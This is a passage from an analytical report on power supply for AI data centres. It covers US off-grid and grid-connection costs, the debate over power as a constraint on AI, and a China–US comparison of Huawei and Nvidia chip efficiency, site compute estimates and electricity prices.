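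Other companies have followed anyway. The research firm Cleanview found in early 2026 that a third of planned American data centres would have their own power supply, mostly gas, according to E&E News' *Data centers' share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*. Morgan Stanley expects new on-site gas to provide 22 GW by 2028. But Horton reports that portable turbines now also take longer to get because so many companies want them.

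Solar panels and batteries are easier to buy than turbines, but an off-grid site needs enough of them to keep running through the longest cloudy spell of the year, which is far more than it needs on an average day. Two sites with almost the same annual sunlight can therefore have very different power costs. Newkirk and colleagues estimate 21 cents per kilowatt-hour at a dry site in Colorado and 61 cents at a foggy one in northern California.

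### What a year of waiting costs

Newkirk and colleagues published a model in November 2026 that puts a price on delay. It compares four ways of powering the same data centre:

- a grid connection
- an off-grid gas plant with diesel backup
- off-grid solar and batteries that distribute alternating current (AC)
- off-grid solar and batteries that distribute direct current (DC)

The data centre has 100,000 H100 chips and trains AI models almost continuously. The researchers simulated its hourly demand at 4,317 locations across the continental United States, including cooling for the local climate and the energy lost each time the current is converted. For each location, an algorithm searched for the cheapest off-grid design of each type that could meet the full demand in at least 99% of hours.

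The usual way to compare power sources is the levelised cost of energy, which is lifetime cost divided by lifetime electricity. Both are discounted, in this case by 7% a year, so that money and electricity count for less the later they come. The new step is to treat the computing lost during construction as another cost:

**lost compute = idle hours × number of chips × rental price per chip-hour**

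**speed-adjusted cost = (construction + operation + lost compute) ÷ electricity delivered**

Solar takes two years to build, and gas takes about four, including the wait for a turbine. A grid connection takes two and a half to five years, depending on the region. The market rate for renting an Nvidia H100 chip is $2.40 an hour.

Waiting for a grid connection can cost a data centre more than using expensive off-grid power. Renting out 100,000 H100s would bring in $2.1 billion a year, and the site would use about 0.9 TWh of electricity a year. Off-grid solar on direct current would cost 27 cents per kilowatt-hour in West Texas, compared with about 5.5 cents for grid power in Houston. Solar would therefore add about $190 million a year to the site's electricity bill, or roughly $2.3 billion over 25 years after discounting. If solar gets the chips running one year sooner, the extra $2.1 billion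 in rental income doesn't quite cover that added cost, but three years would bring in $6.3 billion.

The full model gives the same pattern. The grid is usually cheapest on energy cost alone. When lost compute is included, solar and batteries on direct current are cheapest in 85% of locations. The grid is cheapest in the other 15%, including East Texas and Georgia, where power costs less than 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and a connection takes three years. Gas is almost never the cheapest option, because places with cheap gas tend to have cheap grid power too.

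If a gas plant takes three years instead of four, gas becomes the cheapest option in 35% of locations, mainly in cloudy regions such as the upper Midwest and the Pacific Northwest. The share of locations where solar on direct current is cheapest falls to 55%, and the grid's share falls to 9%.

Solar panels and batteries supply direct current, so a site that distributes direct current needs no inverters and can use fewer panels and batteries. This saves an average of 18%, or 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with alternating current.

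Several of the model's assumptions favour solar. The two-year building time doesn't account for difficult permits or the hundreds or thousands of acres that the panels need. Some of the protective equipment for large direct-current systems isn't on the market yet. The model uses power plants' waiting times for grid connections because good data on large customers don't exist. The grid price leaves out the cost of upgrades, which favours the grid instead.

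The value of lost compute is the most important assumption. The researchers consider the rental price of $2.40 per chip-hour a minimum, because a company training a leading model may value its chips much more highly than the market does. But the rental price also covers the cost of the chip, and a company whose site is late can often reduce its loss by delaying chip purchases or installing the chips elsewhere. In the median location, solar and the grid cost the same if lost compute is worth $1.61 per chip-hour. If it were worth half the rental price, $1.20, the grid would be cheaper than solar in more than half of locations.

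Horton, who worked on energy policy in the British government, thinks off-grid solar could work for a 100 MW data centre but not for a gigawatt one. She argues that a gigawatt-scale private network needs the same made-to-order transformers as the public grid. The direct-current design would replace many of those transformers with electronic converters, but nobody has shown that such a system works above 100 MW.

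### Using less power at the peak

Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 how much new demand American grids could accept if data centres cut their use at busy times, as those in the northern Hebei trial did. The estimate was 76 GW if the cuts came to 0.25% of the data centres' annual electricity use, and roughly 100 GW if they came to 0.5%.

A 0.25% cut is equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours a year. At the rental price in the speed model, that would cost about $53 per chip, compared with $21,000 per chip for a year of waiting. Newkirk and colleagues didn't model a flexible grid connection that opens early, which could well be cheaper than any of their four options.

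For their estimate, the Duke researchers compared demand with past peaks in each region, but they didn't check whether local lines could carry the extra power. The Council on Foreign Relations takes the estimate to mean that 100 GW could connect without new power plants or new wires, but the estimate doesn't support the claim about wires.

Morgan Stanley doubts that utilities will accept the idea on a large scale. Utilities plan for emergencies such as a six-day winter storm, when batteries that last a few hours would not be enough. American rules don't let a data centre run polluting diesel generators for a week. An operator could switch off its chips instead. Six days is 144 hours, several times the Duke allowance, but at $2.40 an hour the shutdown would cost about $350 per chip, far less than a year's delay. The larger problem may be that a utility has to trust the data centre to switch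 off.

Texas has tried a similar approach with power plants, letting them connect before all the grid upgrades are ready if they agree to cut their output when lines are full. Works in Progress credits this policy for much of how quickly Texas connects new plants. Other grids also offer the option, but developers there mostly avoid it because it disqualifies their plants from payments for being available when demand peaks.

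### Taking over existing connections

Some companies get power sooner by buying or leasing sites that already have a grid connection. Bitcoin mining sites are good candidates because they are large and have transformers and power contracts. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that converted mining sites could supply 10 to 15 GW to AI.

The technology companies' contracts with existing nuclear plants also provide power quickly, but they usually leave less for other customers.

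Keeping old coal plants open indirectly helps utilities supply data centres. When a coal plant closes, the utility has to replace its firm capacity before it can serve new customers. If the plant stays open, the utility can use the new capacity for data centres. Analysts expected 70 to 100 GW of coal plants to close by 2035, and utilities have delayed many of those closures. But 70% of the fleet is at least 40 years old, so the delays mostly postpone the need to replace it.

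### Is power the binding constraint?

CSIS argued in 2025 that electricity was "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing. Its main evidence was that companies chose sites by how soon they could get power, ahead of price or land, and that Musk's company rented generators that cost far more to run than a large power plant. It also said that the biggest technology companies couldn't get enough electricity for the chips they already had.

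Epoch AI published the opposite view that December in an essay by Anson Ho and colleagues, "Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?" Its subtitle called power "less of a bottleneck than you think". Ostrovsky, also writing for Epoch AI, in July 2026, thinks American supply will probably keep up. Chips cost so much more than electricity, he argues, that anyone who can afford the chips can pay extra for power. On this view, American electricity generation stayed flat for two decades because demand did, and it will grow now that customers want more.

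The two sides agree on many of the facts but disagree about whether substitutes for grid power can grow as fast as AI does. Musk's generators are evidence for both sides, since they show that grid power was unavailable and that money could buy a substitute.

The record for 2026 is mixed, but a shortage of power clearly hadn't stopped the build-out by the middle of the year. Large AI data centres in the United States were using about 10.3 GW by then, according to Epoch AI data in Banyan Hill's *The AI Boom Is Running Into a Wall*, an investment newsletter. Horton cites 5 GW for 2025. The two counts may not cover the same sites, but they suggest that capacity roughly doubled in about a year. The largest site also grew in line with its trend.

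But many projects were late. Horton cites a Bloomberg report that only a third of the 12 GW of campuses that companies planned to open in 2026 were under construction in the spring. OpenAI's Stargate programme had 0.3 GW running in April, out of more than 9 GW due by 2029. Some of these delays have causes other than power supply, and developers routinely announce more than they build.

The most direct evidence for CSIS's view comes from the chip industry. Nvidia has confirmed that there are "more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them", according to a Morgan Stanley report quoted in The Tribune's *AI race may depend more on access to power, infrastructure*. Musk predicted something similar in January. If this shortage of sites extends across the whole market, additional chips would add little computing power in the United States until more sites open.

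The power shortage doesn't yet show in chip sales. Morgan Stanley still expects Nvidia and Broadcom, which designs chips for Google and others, to meet their 2027 forecasts, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Broadcom shielded as AI power crunch hits chip supply chain*. It warns that customers could postpone or cancel orders if they have nowhere to install the chips, and that makers of memory and optical parts would suffer first. Nvidia's customers can also send chips abroad. The bank has cut its forecast of the American share of the world's computing capacity from 60% to 55%, according to The Tribune's *Morgan Stanley cuts US global computing share forecast to 55 pc*.

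So far, Epoch AI has been closer to the truth about the national total, and CSIS about individual projects. In 2026 the availability of power largely determined where companies could build and how long they waited, and it probably slowed total growth somewhat. Getting enough power will be harder in 2027 and 2028. Anthropic expects American AI to need at least 50 GW by 2028, nearly five times the mid-2026 figure, and companies have already used many of the easiest sites.

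### Federal rules, household bills and local votes

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for data centres that need more than 100 MW and for the power plants and lines that serve them. The order also opened federal land to such projects. It can shorten environmental reviews but not the wait for a transformer, and it doesn't bind the states and local governments that make most land-use decisions.

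States and utilities have traditionally set the terms for connecting large customers. In October 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees transmission between states, to write national rules for customers above 20 MW. Under his proposal, data centres would pay for all the grid upgrades they cause. Those that agree to cut demand when asked, or that bring their own generation, would have their connection requests studied faster. That December the commission told PJM to write clear rules for data centres that share a site with a power plant.

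Who pays for grid upgrades has become the main political issue. Utilities recover the cost of new lines and substations from all their customers, so households can end up paying for upgrades a data centre needs. According to a report for Virginia's legislature, this could add $37 a month to a typical household's bill.

The effect of data centres on electricity prices is so far unclear. A 2025 study from the Berkeley laboratory found that states where electricity demand grew tended to have lower average prices, because utilities could spread their fixed costs over more sales. Webster and Willey (2026), in *Powering AI*, expect data centres to lower bills where regulators make them pay for the equipment they need.

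PJM's region, which includes Virginia, shows what can happen when firm capacity runs short. The cost of PJM's capacity auction, which pays plants to be available at peak demand, rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a year. In the first quarter of 2026, wholesale prices were 76% higher than a year before, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Some analysts blame PJM's forecasts more than actual demand. Prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many new data centres but relies less on forecasts.

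Many Americans now oppose new data centres near their homes. Opponents blocked more than 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first months of 2026, according to SoylentNews. In July, New York became the first state to freeze construction of large data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium on data centres above 20 MW.

On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). The measures would restrict construction, and opponents of data centres cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Each measure covers a small area, so developers can often build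 elsewhere. But if places with spare power refuse them, developers may have to wait longer for power.

### Ireland, the Netherlands and west London

Europe also has more trouble delivering electricity than generating it. Morgan Stanley doubts that Europe can host much of the computing that the United States has no room for, because Europe's power is limited and its planning approvals are slow.

Ireland has gone furthest in restricting grid connections for data centres. They used 22% of its metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015, and most of them are around Dublin. The grid operator, EirGrid, largely stopped accepting new data centres there in the early 2020s and said the pause could last until 2028. Under rules the energy regulator set in December 2025, a new data centre must provide enough generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the power it requests, and most of its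 electricity must eventually come from new Irish renewables.

The high-voltage grid is full in much of the Netherlands, and in 2025 more than 10,000 businesses and other large users were waiting for a new or larger connection. Amsterdam stopped approving data centres for a year in 2019, and in 2022 the national government barred the largest ones from all but a few locations.

Data centres can crowd out other electricity users, as they did in west London. They had reserved so much grid capacity along the M4 motorway that in 2022 the Greater London Authority warned housing developers in three boroughs that they might have to wait until as late as 2035 for a connection. Network companies later found ways to connect smaller housing projects sooner, but large ones still had to wait for new substations and cables.

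## Making up for less efficient chips with more electricity

Chinese AI chips do less arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's, but a Chinese company with enough of them can still match an American data centre by using more electricity. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, which sells them under the name Ascend.

### What sets compute per watt

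A chip calculates with billions of switches called transistors, each of which uses energy when it flips. Smaller transistors use less, so a manufacturing process that makes them smaller usually gives more compute per watt. Manufacturers name their processes in nanometres (nm), with lower numbers for newer ones, although the names no longer match any physical dimension. TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's newest chips, called Rubin, on a 3 nm process that fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre. Huawei's manufacturer, the Chinese company SMIC, fits 113 million with its best process in mass production, according to Epoch AI.

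Shorter numbers also save energy. AI models tolerate rounding, so developers have moved from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and sometimes 4-bit ones. An H100 does twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. Developers probably train most leading models with 8-bit floating-point numbers, a format that covers both very large and very small values. Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, doesn't support that format and has to use 16-bit numbers.

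Memory matters because a chip waiting for data still draws power. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortens the wait by stacking memory beside the processor and connecting the two with thousands of very short wires. The 910C can read 3.2 terabytes (TB) a second from its memory, about the same as an H100, while Nvidia's B200 can read 8 TB.

Slow links between chips waste power in the same way, and the links themselves use power. Copper cables use little power, but they carry fast signals only a few metres. Longer links need optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light and back.

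*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists the speed and rated power of the main chips. At 16-bit precision, the 910C does about 1.1 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with 1.4 trillion for the H100 and 2.25 trillion for the B200.

### Why China uses older manufacturing processes

Chip makers print circuits onto silicon with light, a step called lithography. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light, whose short wavelength lets them print very fine lines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and export controls prevent it from selling them to China.

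SMIC therefore uses older machines with a longer wavelength. It can still print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but each exposure takes time and adds a chance of error. Blablová and Rahman reported that fewer than 50% of SMIC's 7 nm chips worked, compared with 90% of TSMC's.

Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. SMIC's next process should fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area. TSMC is also improving, so its density lead should stay at roughly two to one.

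Huawei can make each chip faster by putting more silicon in it, but the extra silicon also uses power, so compute per watt improves little. In the longer term, it plans to stack layers of transistors, which shortens the wires inside the chip and saves energy. Huawei plans to first do this in an Ascend chip in 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to do it in 2028, with a finer manufacturing process.

### CloudMatrix 384 against Nvidia's NVL72

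For now, Huawei links large numbers of weaker chips so closely that they work as one machine. Its CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, contains 384 Ascend 910Cs. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* describes a system of 16 racks, 12 for the chips and four for switches. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 fits 72 B200s into a single rack.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
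|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit speed (petaflops) | 300 | about 180 | 1.7 |
| Memory (TB) | 49 | 14 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Link speed per chip (TB per second) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Power (kW) | about 600 | about 145 | 4.1 |
| Trillion operations per second per watt | 0.5 | 1.24 | 0.4 |

A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second. The ratios for memory, bandwidth and power come from SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, and the power figures in kilowatts are approximate.

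CloudMatrix is the faster machine and has far more memory, but it needs 2.5 times as much power for the same amount of computation. Most of this difference comes from the chips, since the B200 is about 2.1 times as efficient as the 910C. The rest probably comes from the equipment around them. At 700 watts each, the 384 chips use about 270 kW, less than half of the machine's total power. The network has 6,912 optical modules, or 18 per chip, according to Forrester's *Huawei Just Raised The Stakes*.

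In both this network and Nvidia's NVL72, every chip can reach every other one directly, and the NVL72's chips do so at more than twice the speed. Forrester considers Huawei's network superior because of these direct connections, but its advantage is that it links more chips, which helps with models that need more memory than 72 chips have.

CloudMatrix also depended on foreign parts. A teardown found TSMC silicon and South Korean memory in the 910C, and ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* reported that Huawei had not yet built a CloudMatrix entirely from Chinese components. Its performance is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese factories can achieve on their own.

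### What the Atlas 950 changes

Huawei scheduled its next machine, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, for the last quarter of 2026. It links up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips, 21 times as many as CloudMatrix. It has 160 cabinets, covers 1,000 square metres and draws 15 to 19 MW, according to the consultant Jeffrey Towson's blog post *MWC 2026 Takeaway 2*.

Each 950DT does about one petaflop at 8 bits, half the speed of an H100, so the full machine is equivalent to about 4,100 H100s (H100e). That works out at 3.6 to 4.6 kW per H100e, compared with about 2 kW for CloudMatrix.

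The Atlas 950 looks less efficient than CloudMatrix mainly because of how Epoch AI calculates H100e. Epoch AI normally compares chips at 8-bit precision, but the 910C has no 8-bit floating-point format, so it compares the 910C's 16-bit speed with the H100's, which gives 0.76 H100e. In 8-bit training, the 910C would do only 38% as much as an H100, and CloudMatrix would need about 4 kW per H100e, about the same as the Atlas 950. The Atlas 950 gains most at 4 bits, where the 950DT doubles its speed.

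Somala and Bye (2026) report in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that the company is aiming for a sevenfold increase in performance over two generations of chips, partly through designs that favour low-precision number formats.

In CloudMatrix, all the chips can communicate at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't manage this for its larger machine of 8,192 chips, so it groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the machine. Data moving between pods shares links that can become congested.

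This arrangement suits models that consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. The operator can spread the experts over thousands of chips and try to keep the heaviest traffic local. It's hard to judge how well this works in practice because Huawei hasn't published the relevant network measurements.

Huawei also plans to combine SuperPoDs into a "SuperCluster" that would reach 524,000 petaflops at 8 bits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster*. The cluster would use 64 SuperPoDs and provide about 265,000 H100e. By Towson's figures, it would draw 1 to 1.2 GW, slightly more than Musk's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, but have about a quarter of the compute. The next version, planned for late 2027, would have more than a million chips and provide roughly a million H100e, still a little less than Colossus 2 has now.

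### Estimating the compute at Huawei's Horinger site

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China by AI compute. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity from satellite images and chip sales in their paper for Epoch AI, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*.

The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the northern zone have few cooling towers, so they are unlikely to hold dense AI servers. Four finished buildings in the other two zones have plenty of cooling equipment on their roofs, so they probably contain AI chips.

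Servers turn their electricity into heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates how much power they can draw. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

The overhead accounts for heat from other equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each unit from its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. It tested the method on a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers. The method gave 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in the permit.

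The model gives 286 MW of IT power for the four Horinger buildings. Epoch AI reduces this to 216 MW because companies have filled only about 76% of the racks in the wider Horinger area. Three of the buildings, totalling 170 MW, were operating by August 2026. One image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower, and others show coloured traces around the fans, a sign that they were turning. Epoch AI expects the fourth building to open in December.

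To work out which chips the power supports, Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales and assumed chips enter use four months after they are sold. This suggests the first building has mostly 910Cs and some older 910Bs, and the other two have only 910Cs. Each chip uses about 1.5 kW, including its share of the servers and network, so 170 MW can power about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. Counting a 910C as 0.76 H100e and a 910B as half that gives a little over 80,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the total at 81,000, or about 2.1 kW per H100e.

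Cottier and Bye's 90% confidence interval for this estimate runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. Where Epoch AI could compare its cooling model with another source, the model's results were 77% to 118% of the other figure. The type and number of chips are also uncertain.

Other evidence suggests that the estimate is about right. Xataka reports that Epoch AI compared its 286 MW figure with the capacity of the site's substation (304 MW) and backup generators (230 MW). The substation also has to power the cooling, so at a PUE of 1.2 it could support about 250 MW of IT power, and the 286 MW figure may therefore be slightly high. The chip count is also plausible, since it is only about 11% of the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026.

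Another check comes from local officials, who say the Horinger area's data centres have 146,000 petaflops of AI computing in total, according to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026). If that total counts 16-bit operations, as Chinese AI totals usually do, Huawei's site would account for about 80,000 petaflops, or 55% of the total, which is plausible for the largest company in the area.

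### Why Colossus 2 has 14 times the compute

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the Tennessee site has 1.11 million H100e, about 14 times as many as Horinger. The ratio ranges from 8 to 31 across the confidence interval for Horinger.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute (H100e) | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 13.7 |
| IT power (MW) | 170 | 946 | 5.6 |
| H100e per MW | 476 | 1,175 | 2.5 |
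| kW per H100e | 2.1 | 0.85 | 0.4 |

Colossus 2 uses 5.6 times as much power as Horinger and gets 2.5 times as much compute from each megawatt. The difference in power explains more of the gap in compute, even though electricity is more plentiful in China. If Huawei's chips were as efficient as Nvidia's, Horinger would still have less than a fifth of Colossus 2's compute.

The 2.5 ratio matches SemiAnalysis' comparison of CloudMatrix and NVL72. This is somewhat reassuring, but both comparisons use the chips' rated speeds. Epoch AI also estimates that the VNET site in Ulanqab has 123,000 H100e on 221 MW, or 1.8 kW per H100e, which would put it slightly closer to Colossus 2.

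Horinger is unlikely to catch up with Colossus 2 soon. One more building, due in early 2028, should bring Horinger to 141,000 H100e on 351 MW, while Colossus 2 should reach 1.82 million H100e by early 2027. Huawei's other large campus, at Wuhu in eastern China, should have about 151,000 H100e at the end of 2027.

The new Horinger building will probably use Ascend 950DTs and add 37,000 H100 equivalents using 135 MW. That is 3.6 kW per H100 equivalent, the same as the low end of the range for the Atlas 950.

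### How much extra power China would need

If an American site does 2.5 times as much arithmetic per watt, a Chinese site with the same PUE needs 2.5 times as much power to match it. For a 1 GW American site:

**extra power = (2.5 − 1) × 1 GW = 1.5 GW**

An extra 1.5 GW of demand all year would come to about 13 TWh, or 0.12% of the electricity China generated in 2025. The table shows the same calculation for two larger efficiency gaps.

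| Comparison | Efficiency gap | Chinese site (GW) | Extra electricity a year (TWh) | Share of Chinese generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger now and Colossus 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 13 | 0.12% |
| Horinger's 2028 building and Colossus 2 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 29 | 0.27% |
| Horinger now and Nvidia's Rubin | 13.5 | 13.5 | 110 | 1.0% |

The last row uses Nvidia's claim that Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200. This row probably overstates China's disadvantage, because it compares a Huawei chip from 2025 with an Nvidia chip from 2026, and Nvidia's figure may apply only to workloads that suit Rubin.

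China could generate the extra electricity for one such site in all three cases, but delivering it would be harder. A 2.5 GW site would be larger than the planned Galaxy campus in Ulanqab. At 13.5 GW, it would need nearly all the computing capacity that companies have committed to build in that city. The site would also need more buildings, substations and cooling.

### What more power can't replace

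Extra electricity can run more chips, but it can't make each chip much faster. Running a chip 10% faster usually requires roughly 10% more voltage, and its power use rises with the speed and the square of the voltage. The chip would use about a third more power and have to get rid of the extra heat. China can therefore use more electricity to make up for less efficient chips only if it has many more of them.

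A 1 GW American site with a PUE of 1.2 and the same efficiency as Colossus 2 would have about 980,000 H100e. Matching that would take nearly 1.3 million 910Cs, but Huawei had sold only 907,000 by the end of March 2026. Even Huawei's entire 2026 production, which Epoch AI estimates at 880,000 H100e, would not quite be enough. SemiAnalysis made the same point in a heading, "China has No Power Constraints, just Silicon Constraints".

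Using more chips also makes failures more common. A B200 counts for about 2.5 H100e, and it takes 3.3 of Huawei's 910Cs to match it. If each chip is equally likely to fail, a Huawei cluster will have 3.3 times as many chip failures as a B200 cluster with the same compute.

Failures matter most in training, where all the chips work in step and one fault can stop the whole run. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Operators regularly save the model's state so they can restart from the last copy, but they still lose the work done since then.

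Huawei's network adds more parts that can fail. At 18 optical modules per chip, a cluster of 1.3 million 910Cs would need about 23 million modules. SemiAnalysis is fairly optimistic about this, because China makes its own networking equipment and has good software for preventing network failures. At least until recently, Huawei had less experience with very large training runs. Blablová and Rahman found that all the runs it had disclosed by mid-2025 used only several thousand chips.

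### What developers say about training on Ascend

Software determines how much of a chip's rated speed developers can use. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, dates from 2007, and most AI tools work well with it. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is more than ten years younger. Developers complain of its bugs, frequent crashes and poor documentation. Huawei has sent engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help move their code to CANN.

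The Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance, compared with the 76% implied by its specifications. If large sites had the same shortfall, matching a 1 GW American site would take about 3.2 GW instead of 2.5.

DeepSeek also tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Around the same time, ByteDance and Tencent said they planned to use Huawei chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

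More recent reports are more favorable to Huawei. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 50,000 Chinese chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. The AI developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and reportedly trained it entirely on Ascend chips. The model topped the rankings of open models within a week, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*. If Z.ai did train it entirely on Ascend, Chinese companies can now train a strong model without Nvidia, though perhaps with more time and engineering work.

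CANN may also improve as more companies use it. Export controls give Chinese developers a reason to find and fix its problems, and the Ascend 950 supports a style of programming closer to CUDA's. Epoch AI still considers CANN years behind, and says Chinese companies choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

Z.ai has also finished building a 1 GW data centre for Chinese chips and switched on part of it, Tom's Hardware reports, citing Bloomberg. Filling the site would take about 550,000 Huawei 910Cs, equal to more than a third of the AI chips Huawei is likely to make in 2026.

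## What cheap electricity is worth

Chinese data centres with Huawei chips need more electricity than American ones with Nvidia chips, but many pay less per kilowatt-hour (kWh). The price difference depends on their location.

Some Chinese data centres pay as little as 3 US cents per kWh on long-term contracts, according to an official figure in Mint's *China's AI power play*. Chen's *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub* puts the price in Ulanqab at 0.32 to 0.35 yuan per kWh. The Financial Times report in Világgazdaság gives 0.358 yuan for Ulanqab and about 0.80 yuan for Beijing. The table converts the yuan prices at the August 2026 rate of about 6.74 yuan to the dollar.

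| Place | Cents per kWh | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| China, cheapest contracts | 3 | long-term purchase agreements, 2025 |
| Ulanqab | 4.7–5.3 | quoted prices, without a breakdown |
| Henan | about 10 | standard tariff with all charges, August 2026 |
| Beijing | about 12 | industrial price |
| Houston | about 5.5 | grid price in Newkirk and colleagues' model |
| Northern Virginia | 7–9 | a property adviser's estimate |
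| US data-centre average | 8.3 | industrial prices in 2024, weighted by data-centre projects |
| US industrial average | 9.6 | average revenue per kWh, August 2026 |

The weighted average comes from Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown*. The industrial average comes from EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) and is what industrial customers paid divided by the electricity they used, so it includes grid charges.

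Chinese and American electricity prices overlap. Electricity in Ulanqab is 3 to 5 cents cheaper than the American averages but barely cheaper than in Houston, and in Beijing it is more expensive than either average. Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings* cites Bank of America analysts' estimate that Chinese industrial bills are 30% lower than American ones on average. The gap may be growing, because American industrial prices rose 7.3% in the year to August. In Virginia, the average price across all customers rose 26.3% in the year to February, according to Facilities Dive (2026).

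Some estimates of how much data centres save on electricity in Ulanqab are too high for most comparisons. An Alibaba Cloud manager said a data centre there saves 5 billion yuan ($740 million) a year, a figure Caixin Global applies to a 1 GW site. Running at full power all year, such a site would use 8.76 TWh, so electricity would have to be 0.57 yuan per kWh cheaper in Ulanqab to save that much. It is only about 0.46 yuan cheaper than in Beijing, and the gap with most other cities is smaller because their electricity is cheaper than Beijing's.

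### How China sets the price

Chinese businesses can buy electricity in the market or have the grid company buy it for them. Those that buy through the grid company pay a published provincial tariff. In June 2026, State Grid's Henan subsidiary charged its largest high-voltage customers 0.585 yuan per kWh, of which 0.319 yuan was for the electricity. The grid charge added 0.103 yuan and line losses added 0.016. System costs, such as payments to coal plants for standing ready, added 0.118, and government levies made up the remaining 0.029.

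Large customers also pay a monthly charge based on their highest demand, which adds about 0.04 yuan per kWh for a data centre that runs at full power all month. By August the basic tariff had risen to 0.637 yuan per kWh, according to a table from the government of Pingdingshan, a city in Henan. With the demand charge, the total was about 10 US cents per kWh, slightly more than the average American industrial customer paid that month.

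The tariff also varies with the time of day. In August it ranged from 0.33 yuan in the cheapest hours to 1.22 yuan in the most expensive, and a data centre that runs around the clock pays both rates.

Buying power in the market can be cheaper. Five southern provinces now trade electricity under one set of rules, according to Global Times' *China's southern power market opens, giving AI firms new leverage*. In May, nine data centres in Guangdong bought 17.45 million kWh from Guangxi and Yunnan, further west, at about 0.40 yuan per kWh, 0.13 yuan less than in comparable local deals. A 1 GW site uses more than that in a day.

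Market prices sometimes fall below zero on sunny or windy afternoons in Shandong and Sichuan, Yicai Global reports. Shandong's official tariff is lowest from 11:00 to 14:00, according to Solarbe. Buyers still pay grid charges, system costs and levies when the market price is negative. In Henan, these came to 0.25 yuan (3.7 cents) in June.

Zhao and colleagues expect direct supply from wind and solar farms, which avoids some of these charges, to lower the price at Zhongwei to 0.36 yuan, about 20% below the local average. A data-centre manager in Horinger said electricity there cost about two thirds less than in Beijing, according to Xinhua's *Prairie wind propels green computing power development in north China*.

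### Subsidies for Chinese chips

In 2025 local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia began cutting the electricity bills of some large data centres by up to half, but only for sites that use Chinese chips. Technology companies had complained that these chips raised their power costs, according to Harici's *China offers deep energy subsidies to boost domestic AI chip industry*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Sites with Chinese chips can also get lower taxes and cheaper water.

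The subsidy is large enough to cover the extra electricity if a company would otherwise have used Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. Chinese chips use 30% to 50% more electricity per token than the H20, so at half price their electricity bill would be 65% to 75% of the H20's. Nvidia's better chips do about 2.5 times as much work per watt as Huawei's, so even at half price the bill for Huawei's chips would be about 25% higher.

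It isn't clear how low prices go with the subsidy. Harici gives about 0.4 yuan, more than the prices quoted in Ulanqab, which may already include a subsidy. If they don't, a 50% cut would reduce 0.358 yuan to 0.18 yuan, or 2.7 cents.

Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025) argues that Huawei can afford to build systems that use a lot of power when the government pays the electricity bill. But the subsidy only moves the cost to local governments, which would pay about $230 million a year to cover half the bill of a 1 GW site in Ulanqab.

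### What a gigawatt saves

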